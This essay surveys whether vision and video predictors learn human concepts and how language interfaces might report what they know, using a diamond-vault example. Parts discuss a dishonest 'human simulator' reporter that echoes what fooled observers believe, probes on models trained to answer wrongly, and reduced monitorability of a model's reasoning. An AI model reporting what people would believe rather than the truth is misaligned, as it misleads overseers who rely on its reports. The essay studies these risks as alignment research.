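Filtering hardly mattered for everyday objects, but it added about 17 points for species and 23 for landmarks. Unfiltered Instagram pictures probably include plenty of dogs and cups but far fewer beetles, so the researchers' selection seems to matter most for fine distinctions. But people chose to take and share even the unfiltered pictures, so the comparison can't measure the effect of the photographers' choices.

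The effects on video models are smaller. When Assran and colleagues trained a model on the selected YouTube scenes instead of the unselected ones, its average score on six recognition tests rose by 1.4 points. *VidaForge* (2026) compares training V-JEPA 2 from scratch on clips that passed filters for exposure, movement, visual appeal, on-screen text and duplication with training it on clips that failed them. Training on the accepted clips let a probe identify actions correctly 15.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the rejected clips. An unfiltered mixture with twice as many different clips did best, at 16.3%. These accuracies are low because the models were still early in training, and longer training might change the ranking.

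Garrido and colleagues also got their best results on intuitive physics from the least carefully selected of V-JEPA's three training sources, a collection of YouTube tutorials. V-JEPA evidently doesn't need carefully selected ten-second clips to learn that objects persist. But tutorials are an unusual sample of the world, because they usually show someone holding an object up to the camera and demonstrating what it does.

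### Crops that assume one object

Some training methods rely on the assumption that a picture mainly shows one object. A network trained to produce similar outputs for two crops of the same picture will learn something useful if both crops show parts of the same dog. But in a picture of a living room, one crop might show a couch and the other a refrigerator, and the network would learn to treat them as similar.

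Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) argued in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that contrastive learning worked because ImageNet pictures usually have a single object near the centre. They trained one network on 118,000 everyday scenes and another on 118,000 single objects, cut from such scenes along boxes that people had drawn. The network trained on cut-out objects scored 75.3 out of 100 at recognising single objects, compared with 71.9 for the one trained on scenes, but it scored lower on whole scenes (59.6 compared with 64.4). Purushwalkam and Gupta suggest that the network trained on scenes could use the background and other objects as clues.

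Later papers differ on how serious the problem is. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) found that the same kind of training also works well on pictures of scenes. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports significant improvements from placing crops around objects. In Purushwalkam and Gupta's own test the gap was under four points, so one-object pictures seem to help the network separate objects but don't seem essential. A vault predictor that learns by forecasting footage doesn't need to compare crops.

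### Simulators, weather records and robots

Simulated data has no photographer, but it can contain human concepts even more directly. A program that simulates a pole on a cart stores the bodies, joints, masses and forces as separate variables and draws its pictures from them. A network trained on those pictures learns about a world that consists of a few human variables, much as AlphaZero's board came already divided into pieces. Finding the variables inside such a network is therefore weaker evidence about networks trained on real footage than it seems. Failing to find them, as Vafa and colleagues did with gravity, is more worrying.

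GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather rather than a set of raw measurements. Weather stations, balloons and satellites cover the atmosphere unevenly, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts fills the gaps with a physical model. The model makes a short forecast, the software corrects it towards the available observations, and the next forecast starts from the corrected state. ERA5 therefore has values for temperature, wind, humidity and other standard variables at every point on a grid. Over a remote stretch of ocean, these values may depend more on the model's equations than on any nearby instrument. GraphCast thus learned from patterns of wind and pressure that equations written by people had helped to produce.

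People also shape what robots record. Assran and colleagues trained the version of V-JEPA 2 that plans a robot arm's movements on less than 62 hours of video from a collection called DROID, without task labels or rewards. But people recorded DROID by steering robot arms through everyday tasks, so the arms reach for cups and handles much more often than an arm moving at random would.

### What a child's head camera records

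Some of the least selected video comes from cameras that small children wear. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) used video from three children, recorded between the ages of 6 and 31 months, usually for an hour or two a week. Orhan and Lake trained separate networks on each child's video. The largest set was 194 hours long.

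Across nine tests of recognising things and marking out their shapes, the network trained on that child's video averaged about 70% of the score of the same network trained on ImageNet. An untrained network averaged 19% of that score, so the child's video produced roughly 63% of the improvement that ImageNet did. The network trained on the video also placed dogs near dogs and vehicles near vehicles, though its training used no labels.

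The network trained on the child's video depended more on backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. The camera's movement may not be the cause, because networks trained on small samples of ImageNet had the same weakness. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network needs training images of objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate objects from backgrounds. They also trained networks on 200 hours of Kinetics clips and 200 hours from adults' head cameras, which averaged 75% and 66%. The standard errors were about 7 points, so the difference is too small to show that the choice of clips mattered much.

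The more recent *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) got much further with a different training method. The researchers trained a model on 868 hours of video from 34 children aged from about five months to five years. The model receives one complete frame and 10% of the patches of a frame from less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. To mark out an object, the researchers shift one patch of it and check what else the model predicts will move. "Zero-shot" means they do this without training the model on labelled examples, or even training a probe.

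The model judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It outlined objects about as well as some networks trained on outlines drawn by people, but not as well as SAM 2, which learned from a very large number of human annotations. It scored close to 100% on most kinds of question about what happens when a hand moves an object, while a V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's video did not. Another version, trained on 132 hours of video from a single child, did about as well on most tasks.

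Aw and colleagues also trained the same model on about 670 hours of Kinetics clips and on about 7,000 hours of varied video. The version trained on the children's video achieved most of the performance of these other two versions. This is good evidence that a model can learn about solid, movable things from video that nobody had edited to show them clearly.

However, the tests cover only part of what people mean by an object. In the test with the hand, the researchers revealed where the hand ended up, and a prediction passed if it was closer to the real outcome than the unchanged first frame was. The test doesn't cover objects that disappear from view. The researchers also built into their procedure the idea that an object is whatever moves together. The model only predicted movement. Aw and colleagues leave open how a learner would acquire named categories, such as "diamond".

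Even this video reflects human choices. A child turns towards faces and toys, adults hold things up for the child to see, and most objects in a home were made for people to use. Parents also decide when to switch the camera on.

In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) tested one of these influences, the direction of the wearer's eyes. They took about 3,600 hours of video from 931 people's head cameras and used a model to predict where each person was looking. Training on crops around the predicted gaze raised accuracy at identifying cat and dog breeds to 48%, from 35% with the full view. But on average, crops from the middle of the frame came within a point of the gaze crops on everything except recognising individual objects, where they scored 62.8% and the gaze crops 67.0%. So eye direction seems to add little to head direction.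 We can't tell from this comparison how much head direction contributes, because the wearer's head pointed the camera in every version.

### Is the smaller gap the one that matters?

Almost every network that researchers have examined learned from data that people had framed, edited or filtered. One pessimistic conclusion is that a predictor trained on an unselected stream could share fewer of our concepts than DINOv2 or V-JEPA does.

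Hardly anybody will train a capable system on data recorded without human selection. Cameras and storage cost money, and people install them to record things they care about. The SmartVault's camera points at the pedestal because somebody wants to keep the diamond. If future systems also learn from data collected for human purposes, today's models are a better guide to how far those systems' concepts will differ from human ones.

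For solid objects, the second argument seems stronger, since models trained on children's video came fairly close to those trained on selected clips. It is less reassuring about finer distinctions, such as between the diamond and a glass copy. DINOv3's developers could improve its recognition of species by adding more pictures of them, but they couldn't do the same with thefts that nobody has noticed. Future systems may also collect more of their own data. A robot that explores a building by itself would produce data with less human choice in it than DROID.

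None of the existing comparisons isolates the effect of a person choosing where to point the camera. The experiment in *VidaForge* changed the filter but drew every clip from the same collection, while Orhan and Lake changed the people, places and variety of scenes along with the camera. A better experiment would put two cameras in the same homes for the same hours, one on a person's head and the other on a motorised mount that turns in random directions at similar speeds. Researchers would train separate copies of the same model on each recording and on a curated selection from the head camera. They would need test pictures from both cameras, because well-framed photographs would favour the model trained on the head camera's recording.

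The randomly aimed camera would record a lot of ceiling, so its model would probably learn more slowly. If the model catches up as the amount of footage grows, human aim only speeds up learning, which supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it levels off at a lower score, people were supplying part of the concept when they chose where to look.

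## Can a language interface translate for a predictor that never learned from text?

A predictor trained on video can learn a good deal about solid, movable things, but people can't ask it questions. One plan is to add a language interface, which is a connection between the predictor and a language model, trained on examples that people have described. The plan leaves the predictor's own training alone because forcing it to use human concepts might make its predictions worse. If the plan works, the predictor doesn't need to have learned anything from text, because the language model supplies the words afterwards.

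### Three ways to connect them

The cheapest connection is an adapter, a small trained component that converts the predictor's numbers into a form the language model accepts. In the simplest version:

1. The predictor processes a clip and produces a list of numbers, h, for each patch.
2. The adapter computes Wh + b, which has the same length as the lists the language model uses for words.
3. The language model receives these lists, followed by a question, and predicts the answer.
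4. Training adjusts W and b to make the human answer more probable. The predictor and the language model stay fixed.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) examined a system in which a single linear layer, trained on captioned pictures, connected the image model BEIT to the language model GPT-J. Although BEIT had learned without language and GPT-J had learned from text, some of GPT-J's neurons helped turn the converted pictures into words. A linear layer can't do much computation, which suggests that BEIT's concepts were fairly accessible. But GPT-J can do a great deal, so this is weaker evidence than a linear probe would give.

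Developers can also train the predictor and the language model together. For systems like theirs, Assran and colleagues describe both this end-to-end training and the option of keeping the vision model frozen. End-to-end training may fit the two models together better, but it changes the predictor. If the combined system then answers a question about theft, the concept may have come from the captions used in training. *VL-JEPA* (2025) describes a system trained on a large amount of human description, first captions and then questions. The system processed 2 billion captioned images before its training on videos began.

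The third option is a separate language model that answers questions about the predictor's internal activity. It receives numbers from a chosen layer along with a question such as "Does the system expect the stone to move?" Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, for instance because they chose the clip. Unlike a probe, it can accept questions that the researchers didn't plan for, although its accuracy on those questions will be untested. If the predictor is itself a language model, the answering model can start as a copy of it, which already processes activity in that format. A copy of a video predictor couldn't process the text of the question, so the answering model would have to be a different model, with an adapter to convert the video predictor's activity into a format it can use.

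### Does it matter that the predictor never saw text?

Developers usually attach language models to image models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captions. Assran and colleagues instead used V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained without any language, and believed they were the first to build a system for answering questions about videos this way. With a language model attached, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.0 out of 100 on PerceptionTest and 76.9 on TempCompass, two sets of questions about videos.

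*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) came closer to a direct test. It attached the same small language model to V-JEPA and to SigLIP, kept both encoders frozen, and used the same captions and questions for training. Early in training, the V-JEPA version scored about the same as the SigLIP one on general knowledge (64.1 versus 63.5) and much higher on direction of movement (59.7 versus 39.9).

So an encoder trained without captions was at no disadvantage. The comparison is imperfect because SigLIP processes each frame separately, which makes movement harder to detect for reasons unrelated to language. The language model could also have answered some of the knowledge questions from its own training text. Still, a predictor trained without text can evidently supply the information a language model needs to answer many ordinary questions about a video.

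### When the answer is inside but never comes out

Kim and colleagues also found a case where the interface failed badly. They made 540 test questions from videos showing two copies of a clip, sometimes playing at different speeds. The model had to classify one copy as faster than, slower than or the same speed as the other. The researchers then trained probes to recover the answer at each stage between V-JEPA and the language model's reply.

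| Where the researchers looked (chance is 33.3%) | Trained on captions and questions | Trained with edited videos as well |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA's activity | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| After the adapter | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Inside the language model, at the point where it answers | 47–54% | 96% in later layers |
| The model's own answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

The model trained on captions had information about speed but largely ignored it. When the researchers changed the speed, it gave the same answer 89% of the time. Captions seldom mention how fast things happen, so training had not required the model to use this information, and someone who judged the system by its captions would not have noticed the problem.

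The edited videos fixed this. In one of the 14 kinds of edit, a person opens a rice cooker, and the reversed clip shows the same person closing it. The model sees both versions with the same question. Let z be V-JEPA's numbers for the original and z′ its numbers for the edited version, with matching positions lined up. Then define

content: c = (z + z′) ÷ 2, and change: d = (z − z′) ÷ 2.

If the interface scores an answer with weights g, the original gets g·c + g·d and the edited version gets g·c − g·d. The right answers are opposite, so g·c shifts one score away from its right answer by as much as it shifts the other towards it. If the weights can treat content and change separately, training therefore pushes g·c towards zero, and the interface has to answer from the change.

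Edited videos made up only about 6% of the training examples, but they raised scores on speed questions from existing tests by 38 points. When the researchers used ordinary human-labelled questions about time instead, scores on speed didn't improve. The edits helped SigLIP much less, since an interface can only use information that the encoder makes available. At the end of training, the SigLIP version got 55.7% right on speed ratios it had not trained on, compared with 98.7% for V-JEPA.

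People can see how fast a clip is playing, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had made the edits themselves. When a theft fools the camera, people can't see it in the footage, and researchers don't already know the right answer.

### Matching without captions

Captions also introduce human mistakes into the training data, so it would be better if the interface didn't need them. If a predictor and a language model represent the world with the same structure, a developer might be able to match their representations using that structure alone.

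Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with classes such as "cat" and "airplane". For each class they averaged an image model's numbers for many pictures and a language model's numbers for several descriptions. They then made two tables, X with the similarities between the classes' pictures and Y with the similarities between their descriptions. The matching π pairs picture class i with description π(i), and the researchers looked for the one that minimises

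sum over i and j of the difference between X(i, j) and Y(π(i), π(j)).

Ten classes can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, and a random guess gets 10% of the classes right on average. DINOv2, which learned without captions, got 80% of the classes right on one collection and 100% on another when the researchers paired it with suitable language models.

This result is impressive, but people had already sorted the pictures into classes. When a program grouped the pictures instead, at best about 51% were named correctly. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added classes, even though they had used the correct matches to select the best-fitting classes. Some ideas, such as freedom of speech, may have no counterpart in pictures.

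The method also fails when two concepts have the same similarities to all the others. Suppose a diamond and a glass copy both have a similarity of 0.8 to a ring and 0.3 to a pedestal, in pictures and in text. Swapping the words "diamond" and "glass copy" then leaves the sum unchanged, so the method can't determine which word belongs to which object.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, had much more success by translating only between models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers. They trained the translator using a million passages for each model, with no passage in common. It had to preserve distances between passages, produce lists typical of the target model, and recover the original list after translating it there and back. It picked the right passage out of 8,192 in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

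Translation to and from CLIP, which had learned from pictures as well as text, was much less reliable. Success ranged from almost nothing to 35% when translating into CLIP, and from almost nothing to 72% when translating out of it. Even here, the inputs were all text. Jha and colleagues propose their strong version of the Platonic hypothesis only for models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, so it doesn't cover translation between a camera predictor and a language model.

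An easier compromise is to map the predictor's representation into that of a model already trained with text. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* describes a linear map from an image model trained without labels into CLIP's representation. Fitting such a map requires showing both models the same pictures, but not writing new captions. The researchers then compared the converted representations of pictures with CLIP's representation of the phrase "in a tree", and the classes that scored highest were often found in trees. The phrase still gets its meaning from the captions CLIP was trained on.

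For distinctions as fine as real and fake, a developer would probably have to go back to human descriptions.

### Ten thousand correct captions

Suppose the developer trains an interface on 10,000 captioned clips from the vault. Each clip clearly shows whether the diamond is there, and every caption is correct. None of the clips shows tampering that people missed.

A direct translator gets all 10,000 right, and so does a human simulator, which only reports what a person watching would believe. On 100 clips in which a thief has fooled the camera, only the translator would be right, because the simulator would give the fooled person's wrong answer every time.

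More captions of the same sort wouldn't help much. If one clip in 100,000 shows a theft that nobody noticed, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. If the sample does include one, its caption will say that the diamond is there, because the person who wrote it was fooled. The translator then matches 9,999 of the captions, and the simulator matches all 10,000.

The captions train the interface to describe what people see, so its own captions can't show which of the two the developer has trained, however good they become. V-JEPA's success at answering questions about videos has the same limitation, because people wrote or checked the answers by watching the videos.

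### Would training favour the translator anyway?

But the translator may be simpler. Kim and colleagues found that reversing a clip, mirroring it or changing its speed shifts V-JEPA's activity in a direction that is partly shared across unrelated videos. Eight example pairs were enough to read changes of speed in new clips better than chance. If the predictor represented "the diamond is really there" this simply, a few truthful examples might be enough to find that representation, and penalizing complexity would make training less likely to produce a more elaborate translator.

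But a video predictor also has to represent what the camera will show, and "diamond on screen" could easily be the simpler of the two.

Adding a language model makes it easier to put the predictor's knowledge into words, but it also makes the dishonest reporter, the human simulator, easier to learn. A human simulator is hard to learn because it needs a model of human understanding, and a language model already largely contains one from its training on text. The adapter then only has to pass on what the scene looks like, which is what captions train it to do.

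Developers could also check the interface's answers for consistency. If one answer is that the diamond is on the pedestal and another is that somebody carried it out, at least one is wrong. This catches careless errors, but an interface that simulates a person who has been fooled would pass, because that person's beliefs are consistent: the diamond is there, nobody touched it and the camera works.

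A harder check uses two nearly identical thefts, one of which leaves a visible clue, such as a tear in a screen placed in front of the camera. An honest reporter should report both thefts, whereas a simulator would report only the one with the tear. But the developer has to know that the thefts differ only in the clue, and a reporter could learn to look consistent on the pairs used in training.

### Cases where the truth is known some other way

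The most direct remedy is to include cases where the developer knows the truth without relying on the camera. Suppose a trusted person sometimes swaps the diamond for a copy that looks identical on video, and records each swap. The developer pairs a clip of the real diamond with a clip of the copy. The footage is the same, so a simulator of someone watching it gives the same answer for both clips and scores exactly 50%. A translator can score 100% if the predictor has inferred the swap from the actions or other sensors.

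This is the rice cooker method, with the visible scene as the content and the hidden swap as the change. But like any staged theft, it covers only tricks people can think of, and the developer needs to know whether the reporter will stay honest on other cases.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of this question. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In one set of sums, the models accepted a result when the prompt named Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest Alice questions, where a developer could check the answers, and tested them on the hardest Bob questions.

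They measured how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The share of the gap recovered is

(probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor),

where the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. If the floor were 0.5 and the ceiling 0.9, a probe that scored 0.8 would recover 75% of the gap. The best kind of probe did recover 75% on average. The models still represented the right answer while they gave the wrong one, and probes trained on easy, trusted cases could usually find it.

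This is encouraging for the approach, but the models had learned from text, so they probably already had accessible concepts of a correct sum or a true statement. Mallen and colleagues also added the mistakes with a small amount of extra training, which may have left those concepts largely intact. We can't assume that a camera predictor has an equally accessible concept of a real diamond.

There is also an argument that no method could guarantee honest answers to every new case. Suppose a method always produced a reporter that never wrongly says "yes" and gets at least one new case right. The developer could add that case to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the reporter covered everything. But some answers depend on what people care about, and the original data might contain nothing about that.

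If surgery turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would look healthy but starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. A reporter trained on easily checked facts about dogs and diamonds has no obvious way to learn that mirroring matters for one and not the other. A reasonable reply is that the process could stop early, at the cases whose answers follow clearly from the training data, and the reporter could answer "unclear" to the rest. It could still answer questions about many hidden thefts, since whether the diamond is in the vault usually has a plain answer even when nobody can see it.

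### When almost any answers can come out "true"

A more general objection comes from logic, where a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, a choice of what each word refers to. Here, the words must refer to things inside the predictor. Training is meant to find an interpretation that makes people's answers true, but there may be many. If eggs and diamonds behaved alike in the training clips, one such interpretation might connect "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, and a reporter that followed it faithfully could still be useless.

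Some of these interpretations are accidents. Suppose the predictor has 10 million features, and each is active in a random half of the clips. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million (2²⁰) patterns, so around ten features will match the developer's twenty answers by luck. With forty answers, a match by even one feature is very unlikely, but an interface can combine features. If it can pick any three and answer "yes" when an odd number of them are active, there are about 1.7 × 10²⁰ possible combinations, and roughly 150 million of them will match all forty answers by luck.

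Ten thousand answers would rule out practically all accidental fits of this size, and a penalty on complexity would discourage larger combinations. But neither rules out an interpretation that fits for a systematic reason. For example, if "the diamond is there" refers to the predictor's representation of a diamond on the screen, all 10,000 captions are true. The reporter is then translating something the predictor does represent, but it gives the human simulator's answers.

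In the extreme case, a reporter could work out what people would say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. Logicians have general methods for constructing such an interpretation for any consistent set of sentences.

The critic who raised this objection proposed training the reporter on the judgments of researchers who study what particular parts of the network do, instead of on people's answers about the vault. Developers would also record when each feature first appeared during the predictor's training. For example, a feature that emerged just after the developers added footage of jewels on a scale would be a better candidate for "real diamond" than one that had been there since the predictor learned to recognise shiny things.

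This would at least make the reporter's answers depend on how the predictor works. But it requires researchers to interpret large parts of a network correctly, which they can't yet do. The reporter would also learn the researchers' consistent mistakes, such as calling an unfamiliar feature by the nearest word they have.

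## Will the most capable AI systems be trained mainly on data other than text?

Developers need a language interface only for a predictor that did not learn from text. If laboratories keep training their leading systems on text, the gap between human and machine concepts will mainly affect special-purpose predictors such as GraphCast, whose storm forecasts meteorologists can check the next day. If they move away from text, the gap will affect the systems that do the most important work, and people will often have no easy way to check that work.

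### A human start, then training on results

Developers of the leading general-purpose models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, still start by training a network to predict human-made text, usually along with images and other media. They then add growing amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Adding pictures and sound hasn't displaced language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a survey with some new experiments, reports that most systems for several kinds of data convert images, audio and robot actions into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text.

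These models are a middle case. The inheritance argument applies to the first stage of their training. In the second stage, a correct proof or a working program earns the same reward whether or not people know the concepts the model used to produce it.

The second stage can be much larger than the first. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, give the example of the mathematics program AlphaProof. They report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton say it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But people wrote the formal definitions it worked with, much as they supplied the pieces and squares for AlphaZero.

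An experiment by Xie and Alanwar gives some reason to think that starting from human data can have lasting effects. They took OpenVLA, a robot policy that already responded to written instructions, and trained it further on ten simulated tasks in the same scene. In every training image they painted a square whose colour identified the task, so the policy could have learned to follow the square instead of the words. When the words and the square conflicted in tests, it followed the words 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy that had never seen the squares. When the words were gibberish, it did the task the square indicated only 7–8% of the time. The researchers suggest that the policy's existing response to words fitted the training data, so using the squares would not have improved the fit.

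Concepts learned from text might survive reinforcement learning for the same reason, as long as they work well enough. But the square was no more useful than the instruction, whereas an unfamiliar concept that solved problems human concepts can't would earn a higher reward, so training would favour it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that people could learn less from it about what the model was doing. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model's concepts had changed.

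### Why some researchers expect a move away from text

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. He had publicly called language models a "dead end" for building truly intelligent systems, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). AMI Labs argues that an intelligent system must predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan, and that learning to continue a text doesn't reliably teach this.

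Silver and Sutton are more concerned with the limits of human judgment. If an expert rates an agent's suggestion before anyone tries it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. The agent can discover that the expert was wrong if its reward depends on the result of trying the suggestion, such as the measured strength of a new material. They add that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and that today's text probably contains mistakes too.

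On this view, a system becomes more capable partly by abandoning human concepts that limit it. A system that explained disease by viruses instead of miasma would give better medical advice, but people would have to learn about viruses before they could ask it the right questions. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human data may make future systems harder to interpret.

Agents trained on the rewards they propose would learn more human concepts than one might expect. Those rewards include exam results, profit, sales and likes, which exist only because people set exams, buy things and approve of one another's posts. An agent rewarded for exam results would do better if it represented what examiners look for, whereas one rewarded for the strength of a material would have much less reason to represent anything about people.

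Silver and Sutton also argued in April 2025, without giving figures, that developers had already used most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model, or soon would. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but partly through reinforcement learning, so their progress doesn't show whether there is enough text left. Even if text runs short, developers could keep starting from the same collection of human writing and get all further improvement from other data, which would produce more of the middle case.

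Xie and Alanwar question whether a system should think in words even if it learned from text. People speak at about 39 bits per second, while their senses take in roughly a billion. Transmitting one second of sensory input at the speed of speech would take nearly ten months, though most of that input isn't worth transmitting. Machines don't have this limit. The survey describes a method called Coconut, which feeds a language model's last internal state back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word. One such state can represent several possible next steps at once, and methods that reason without words have outperformed written reasoning on several tasks. So even a system trained on text could do much of its reasoning in a form that people can't read.

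### What the investors are paying for

Investors have put a lot of money into alternatives to language models. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, although it had no product or research results, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion for a "superlearner" that would discover general knowledge without relying on large amounts of human data, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). The chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs, co-founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, for $8.2 billion in stock, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*.

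Larger companies are also developing world models. Nvidia has an open-source family called Cosmos (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*), and Google DeepMind has Genie 3.

"World model" is a loose label, however. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Many systems with this label also learn from language or take instructions in it:

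- **Atlas**, from World Labs, learned from text, images, video and 3D data together from the start of its training, according to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026).
- **Odyssey-3**, from the Californian company Odyssey, learned from internet videos with descriptions of events, recordings of video games with the players' key presses, and physics simulations, as Inc. Russia reports.
- **PAN 2**, from a university in Abu Dhabi, receives an opening scene and a written description of an action, then predicts the result as video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

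Between February and June 2026, AMI Labs, World Labs, Odyssey and Ineffable raised about $3.4 billion. Only Ineffable's $1.1 billion clearly pays for an attempt to do without human data. LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI had published VL-JEPA, the system that learned from two billion captioned images. The investment is therefore evidence that text alone will not be enough, but weaker evidence that developers will stop using it.

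### Reasons to keep the text

Silver and Sutton's history of the field contains a good argument for text. Programs that learned by trial and error mastered Go, chess, poker and many video games, where a simulator supplied the rules and a clear score, but they didn't progress to open-ended real-world problems. Language models did much better on those problems because human writing contains examples of a huge variety of tasks. Silver and Sutton think agents can now learn to handle such problems through experience, but their main evidence comes from mathematics and from language models already trained on text.

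Experience is also slow to collect outside a simulator. An AI system can propose a drug in minutes, but a trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Silver and Sutton consider this delay a safety benefit because it may limit how fast systems improve themselves. The delay also gives developers a reason to start with what people have already written about drugs.

Language models also have a commercial advantage, since companies already sell them for writing, programming and office work. LeBrun said that AMI, which is starting with fundamental research, isn't the kind of startup that can release a product in three months or have revenue in six. Video generators do earn money, and Germanidis reports in *Runway* that his company, which makes them, added more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in a single quarter, though the essay appeared in a newsletter that Runway sponsors.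 But customers direct these generators largely by describing what they want in words, which gives developers a reason to keep language in the training data.

Researchers disagree about how capable text-based systems can become. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect a lot more from them.

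### How much do robots use language?

Many developers build robot policies on language models so that people can tell the robot what to do. They do this even though robotics should be the easiest field in which to train AI without text, because a robot's success depends on how things move.

Xie and Alanwar tested whether such policies follow their instructions. They ran a version of OpenVLA on simulated tabletop tasks and replaced each instruction with one for a different task that was possible in the same scene. In one collection, all ten tasks used the same scene, so only the instruction showed which one to do. The policy followed the new instruction 97% of the time. In another collection, each task had its own arrangement of objects, and the policy almost always did the task that normally went with the arrangement instead of the new one. A second policy, π0.5, followed the new instruction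 in 28% of these cases, did the usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%.

A robot policy can therefore contain a language model and still act on something other than language whenever the scene alone is enough to predict the right action. The interface trained on captions had a similar fault when it ignored a clip's speed.

Some developers have built a robot system, called mimic-video, on a video generator instead of a language model, arguing that training on pictures and text teaches a model little about physical causes. Xie and Alanwar report that this made learning about ten times as data-efficient. The result is good evidence that video is a better starting point for movement, but weaker evidence about concepts learned without language, because video generators usually learn from clips with written descriptions.

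V-JEPA 2 is a clearer case, because the version that controls robot arms was trained without language. It succeeded in picking up and placing unfamiliar objects 65–80% of the time, though TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) points out that the experiments took place in controlled laboratories. Related models are improving quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes one that succeeded on 89.7% of tasks involving frequent contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier models of its kind. On tasks that required planning over a long period, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%.

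Users still need some way to tell these systems what they want. A picture can show a robot where to put a cup, but it's much harder to draw "don't let anyone borrow this without asking". Xie and Alanwar conclude that following new instructions is the only task for which a robot policy clearly needs language.

### Three possible futures

Developers could keep text at the start of training, connect language to a world model later, or do without human language.

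| Future | How developers would train the leading systems | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | On human text and other media, then by reinforcement learning | Language models keep improving with more reinforcement learning, and do as well as world models at physical tasks |
| Language added to a world model | On video and the effects of actions, with words connected afterwards | Policies built on video do better even at following new instructions, and laboratories spend more on video training than on text |
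| No language | By trial and error, without human text | A system without human text does well at open-ended work outside games and formal proofs |

The evidence in late 2026 suggests that general-purpose systems will be trained on text first. The main uncertainty is how far reinforcement learning moves a model from that starting point. Researchers can't tell this from published totals of training data. In AlphaProof's case, human proofs were a tiny share of the data but may have had a large influence or hardly any. They could learn more by running the same probes on a model before and after reinforcement learning. If probes for human concepts kept working but deleting those concepts harmed the model's performance less and less, the model would probably be relying on something else.

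Adding language to a world model seems most likely in robotics. Xie and Alanwar recommend something similar for AI systems in general. They would use language for communicating with people and let the system use other representations internally, and they accept that this makes it harder to audit. Developers would then have to solve the problem of the reporter and the hidden theft for the leading systems, without assuming that the predictor already had a concept of a fake diamond. Atlas and Odyssey-3 fall between this future and one where models learn from text first, because they learned from language and video together. For such systems, the order of training matters less than whether the text changed how the model represents visual input.

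There is least evidence for a future in which the most capable systems are trained without language. Ineffable would have to show that the approach behind AlphaZero works where no rulebook defines winning. Even then, people might use language to set the system's goals. Silver and Sutton propose one scheme in which a user says "improve my fitness", and a separate network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. That network would need to interpret "fitness" as the user means it, while the agent would only need to increase the reward.
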